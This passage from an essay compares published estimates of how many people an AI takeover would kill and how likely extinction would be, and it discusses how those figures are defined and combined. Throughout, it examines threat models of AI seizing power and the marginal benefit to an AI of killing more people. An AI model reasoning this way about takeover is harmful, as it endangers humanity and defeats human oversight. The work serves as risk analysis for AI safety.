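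The 85% combines two possibilities, which Greenblatt separated in the comments on Redwood Research's essay. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade with others, such as aliens, would give it enough reason to do so. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 84%.

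That is probably too high, even on his own assumptions. The 75% applies only if the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If there were a 60% chance that both conditions hold, the combined figure would fall to about 64%. Greenblatt also accepted that the two possibilities are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds.

Another reader put the chance that trade would save people at no more than 50%, and the chance that the AI would be kind enough to save them at no more than about 25%. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would save people would be at most 63%. The reader's own guesses were lower. The reader objected partly that buyers might want stored or altered copies of people and have no interest in letting people live as they wished.

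These numbers reflect the earlier disagreement about whether slight concern means giving up a fixed share of resources or a fixed amount. One reader estimated that the matter needed to support one person for a second could instead perform about as many calculations as all of today's computers would in three billion years. That is a large absolute amount but a negligible share of what an AI with many galaxies would have. Greenblatt thinks it quite natural for an AI to consider the share. Several readers thought a superintelligence would be more likely to consider the absolute amount, and the evidence from current systems does not settle who is right.

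Levin's much higher estimate depends partly on which futures count as takeovers. Across all futures, he gave 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant, 8% to outcomes in between and 63% to very few deaths. If takeovers make up only the first two groups, and those in between kill half of humanity on average, then expected deaths after a takeover are

(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%,

which matches his figure. The 78% in the table is 29 divided by 37.

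This calculation doesn't include takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 15 points of Levin's 63%, expected deaths would fall to about 63%, and the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant to 56%. MacAskill thinks people would feel fairly content in most futures where AI disempowers them, so his figure covers many peaceful futures that Levin's seems to leave out. The two may therefore disagree less about how AI would treat people than their figures suggest.

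They could also disagree about how violent a takeover would be. Greenblatt's relatively low figure for deaths during the takeover is based partly on the observation that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule, while an AI might not. Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people would give an AI much better odds than killing 30%. Like premise 4, his question is about the marginal gain from killing more people, but it applies long before only the last survivors are left. Even if 90% died, about 820 million people would remain.

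Nobody in the table gives a figure for the cost of killing the last few thousand people. Such a figure would probably make little difference to most of the estimates, which depend much more on the AI's motives and on what its industry would do.

### Mistakes in comparing estimates

People often compare the chance of extinction after a takeover with the overall chance of extinction. One reader of Redwood Research's essay had to go back through it to check which of these the 25% figure referred to, and Greenblatt agreed to make the conclusion clearer.

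In the forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the overall chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if AI takes over. Assuming extinction from AI requires a takeover, the two figures agree if the expert puts the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 12%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would agree with Greenblatt's figure if they put that chance at about 1.5%. The forecasters may have doubted that AI would take over, rather than that it would kill everyone if it did.

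Public estimates of "p(doom)" are even harder to compare. Axios describes the term as insiders' shorthand for how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. An estimate depends partly on how likely a takeover is, and it can also include disasters that people survive. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a 20% p(doom) about what its author thinks would happen to the last survivors of a takeover.

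Expected deaths are also easy to confuse with the chance of extinction. Expected deaths would be 50% of humanity if every takeover killed half of all people, with no chance of extinction, or if half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, with a 50% chance of extinction. The forecaster Linch, replying to MacAskill, found death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than anything like 35%. On that view, hardly any takeovers would kill about half of humanity, even if the average were 50%.

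If a takeover left 5,000 people alive, killing them as well would raise the share of humanity killed by less than one part in a million, but it would make humanity extinct. An estimate of expected deaths is therefore almost useless for judging whether an AI would kill the last survivors.

Estimates also cover different periods. Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years of a takeover, while MacAskill's figure stops at 2100. Neither estimate would include an extinction caused by waste heat from industry growing at only 2% a year, because it would take more than four centuries.

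Even one person may count deaths differently at different times. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt did not count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live a normal lifespan but did not let human civilisation continue. This outcome could count as extinction under the definition in his later essay, because everyone might be dead within 300 years.
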